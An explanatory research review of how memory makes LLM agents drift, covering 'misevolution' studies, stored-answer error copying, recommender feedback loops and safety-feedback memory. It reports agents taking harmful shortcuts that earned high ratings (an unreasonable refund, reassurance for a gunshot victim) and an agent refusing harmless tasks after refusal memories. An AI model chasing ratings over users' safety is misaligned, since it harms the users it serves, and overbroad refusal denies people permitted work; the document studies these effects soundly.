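Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself lead to harm. In one simulation, a customer-service agent using Qwen2.5-72B served users for 100 rounds and saved its experiences. The researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its rate of unsafe answers jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

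The rating favoured the wrong behaviour, as approval did for the flattering assistant that used multiplicative weights. That assistant changed gradually, but a written lesson can change an agent's behaviour after a single event. This was one simulated run, so it doesn't show how often such sudden changes happen.

To test more models, the researchers wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, reassurance and deep breathing had worked for earlier patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered the same advice to a user who had been shot. Several leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the history. These results show that models will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

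When Shao and colleagues told the agents that their memories were for reference only and that they must decide for themselves, the average rate of harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Neither rate returned to the level seen in agents without memory.

Shao and colleagues also had agents write a tool for one task and reuse it on a second task with a hidden security risk. The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. That figure doesn't separate the effect of reuse from the models' general tendency to write insecure code.

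### Copying stored answers

Memory can also spread ordinary mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past tasks and their answers as examples. One queries health records, one plans a car's path and one identifies attacks on a network. The agents mostly used GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer.

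Reusing a stored answer helps when the answer is right. If it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, and the harness may then save the new wrong answer as another example. As the memory grows, the agent finds closer matches to the current task and copies them more faithfully.

To measure this effect in the driving agent, the researchers let it retrieve the same examples but replaced the stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better with the corrected examples from the start, and the gap widened over time when the harness saved every answer or only those that a language model approved. The gap gradually closed when the harness saved only answers that closely matched the correct one.

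The harness can also delete records. Xiong and colleagues tracked how well the agent did on tasks where it retrieved each record, and deleted a record if it had been used several times with poor results. The table gives the success rate for each policy.

| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
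| Save answers that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Also delete records that the language model scores poorly | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Save answers that match the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Also delete records that led to poor matches | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, though the difference was tiny for the network agent. Deletion improved all three agents when the check was accurate, but it hurt two of them when the language model was the judge, since a judge that approves bad answers can also discard good ones. A deployed agent rarely has correct answers to check against, so its results are likely to fall between these extremes.

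Careful deletion can also make the memory much smaller. When Xiong and colleagues deleted both rarely used and unhelpful records from its memory, the health-records agent scored 42.9% with 248 records, compared with 38.9% with 1,012 records and no deletion.

### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

A recommender system can fill a user's history with its own output. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated this with systems that use language models to recommend films, books and businesses. In each of five periods, the simulation recorded each system's suggestions as if users had chosen them, then retrained the system on the longer record. Retraining changes weights, so this isn't purely learning from context, although one system, A-LLMRec, also puts the user's history into the language model's prompt.

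On film data, A-LLMRec got worse at predicting what users watched when the new records contained only its own suggestions. Its recall, which measures how many of a user's real choices it recommends, fell by up to 6.2% over the five periods. When real choices made up half of the new records, recall rose by 23.7%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since real choices contain information about what users like, but the comparison suggests that the system needs this outside information to keep improving.

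The researchers also checked which item in each user's history received the most attention from the language model. For 86% to 92% of users, it was one of the system's earlier suggestions. When half of the new records were genuine, the share fell to between 45% and 65%. The researchers interpret the high share as the system reinforcing its own signals. But the mixed history contained half as many suggestions, so the share would probably have fallen by a similar amount even if the model did not favour them.

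Another system, LLMRec, used a language model to write profiles of users. On the film data, the model guessed users' occupations wrongly 93% of the time, and the error rate stayed above 93% in later periods. It often described people as film critics, an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. A person's job is hard to infer from the films they watch, so more viewing records are unlikely to correct the guess. False profiles also matter outside recommendation, because memory profiles made several chatbots more sycophantic in Jain and Park's study.

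### Saving lessons about safety

The agents in SEABench never saw their safety scores, so the benchmark could not show whether agents learn from such feedback. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding 50 harmful tasks to an agent's experience and controlling what it remembered about them. Memories of carrying out the tasks made the agent less safe. Memories of refusing them largely prevented this decline, even when mixed with memories of carrying them out, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. It had apparently learned to refuse too broadly, much as Han and colleagues' agents applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones.

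In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested safety feedback more directly. The model Qwen3-VL-8B controlled a simulated household robot on ordinary tasks in which hazards arise, such as a tap left running. After each task, a program checked the robot's actions against a set of safety rules and saved examples of hazards the robot had handled well or badly. The model used these examples to revise its written advice for each hazard. On later tasks, it received the advice only when a rule matched the current scene or the robot's next planned action.

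The agent learned from 60 tasks. Sima and colleagues then froze its memory and tested it on 90 others.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with all hazards dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 17.8% |
| Rules and starting advice | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| Rules and advice revised over 60 tasks | 64.4% | 42.2% |

This is correction as defined earlier, because the improvement lasted on new tasks without further feedback. The same rules were active before and after learning, so the rise from 20.0% to 42.2% came from the revised advice. At first, the advice led the robot to deal with hazards too early, such as by turning off a tap before filling a cup. The revised advice also covered when to act, and the robot then completed as many tasks as it had without memory.

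Limiting when each lesson applies seems to have mattered a lot. In a separate comparison, the full system completed 48.7% of tasks while dealing with every hazard. This fell to 24.0% when the harness retrieved rules by general similarity to the scene instead of an exact match, and to 21.3% when it supplied raw examples of past tasks in place of the advice.

The method depends on reliable safety rules before learning starts. A program can check whether a tap is still running once another model has described the scene, but judging whether a dinner note reveals too much about Alice's finances is harder, because the answer depends on who will read the note and why.
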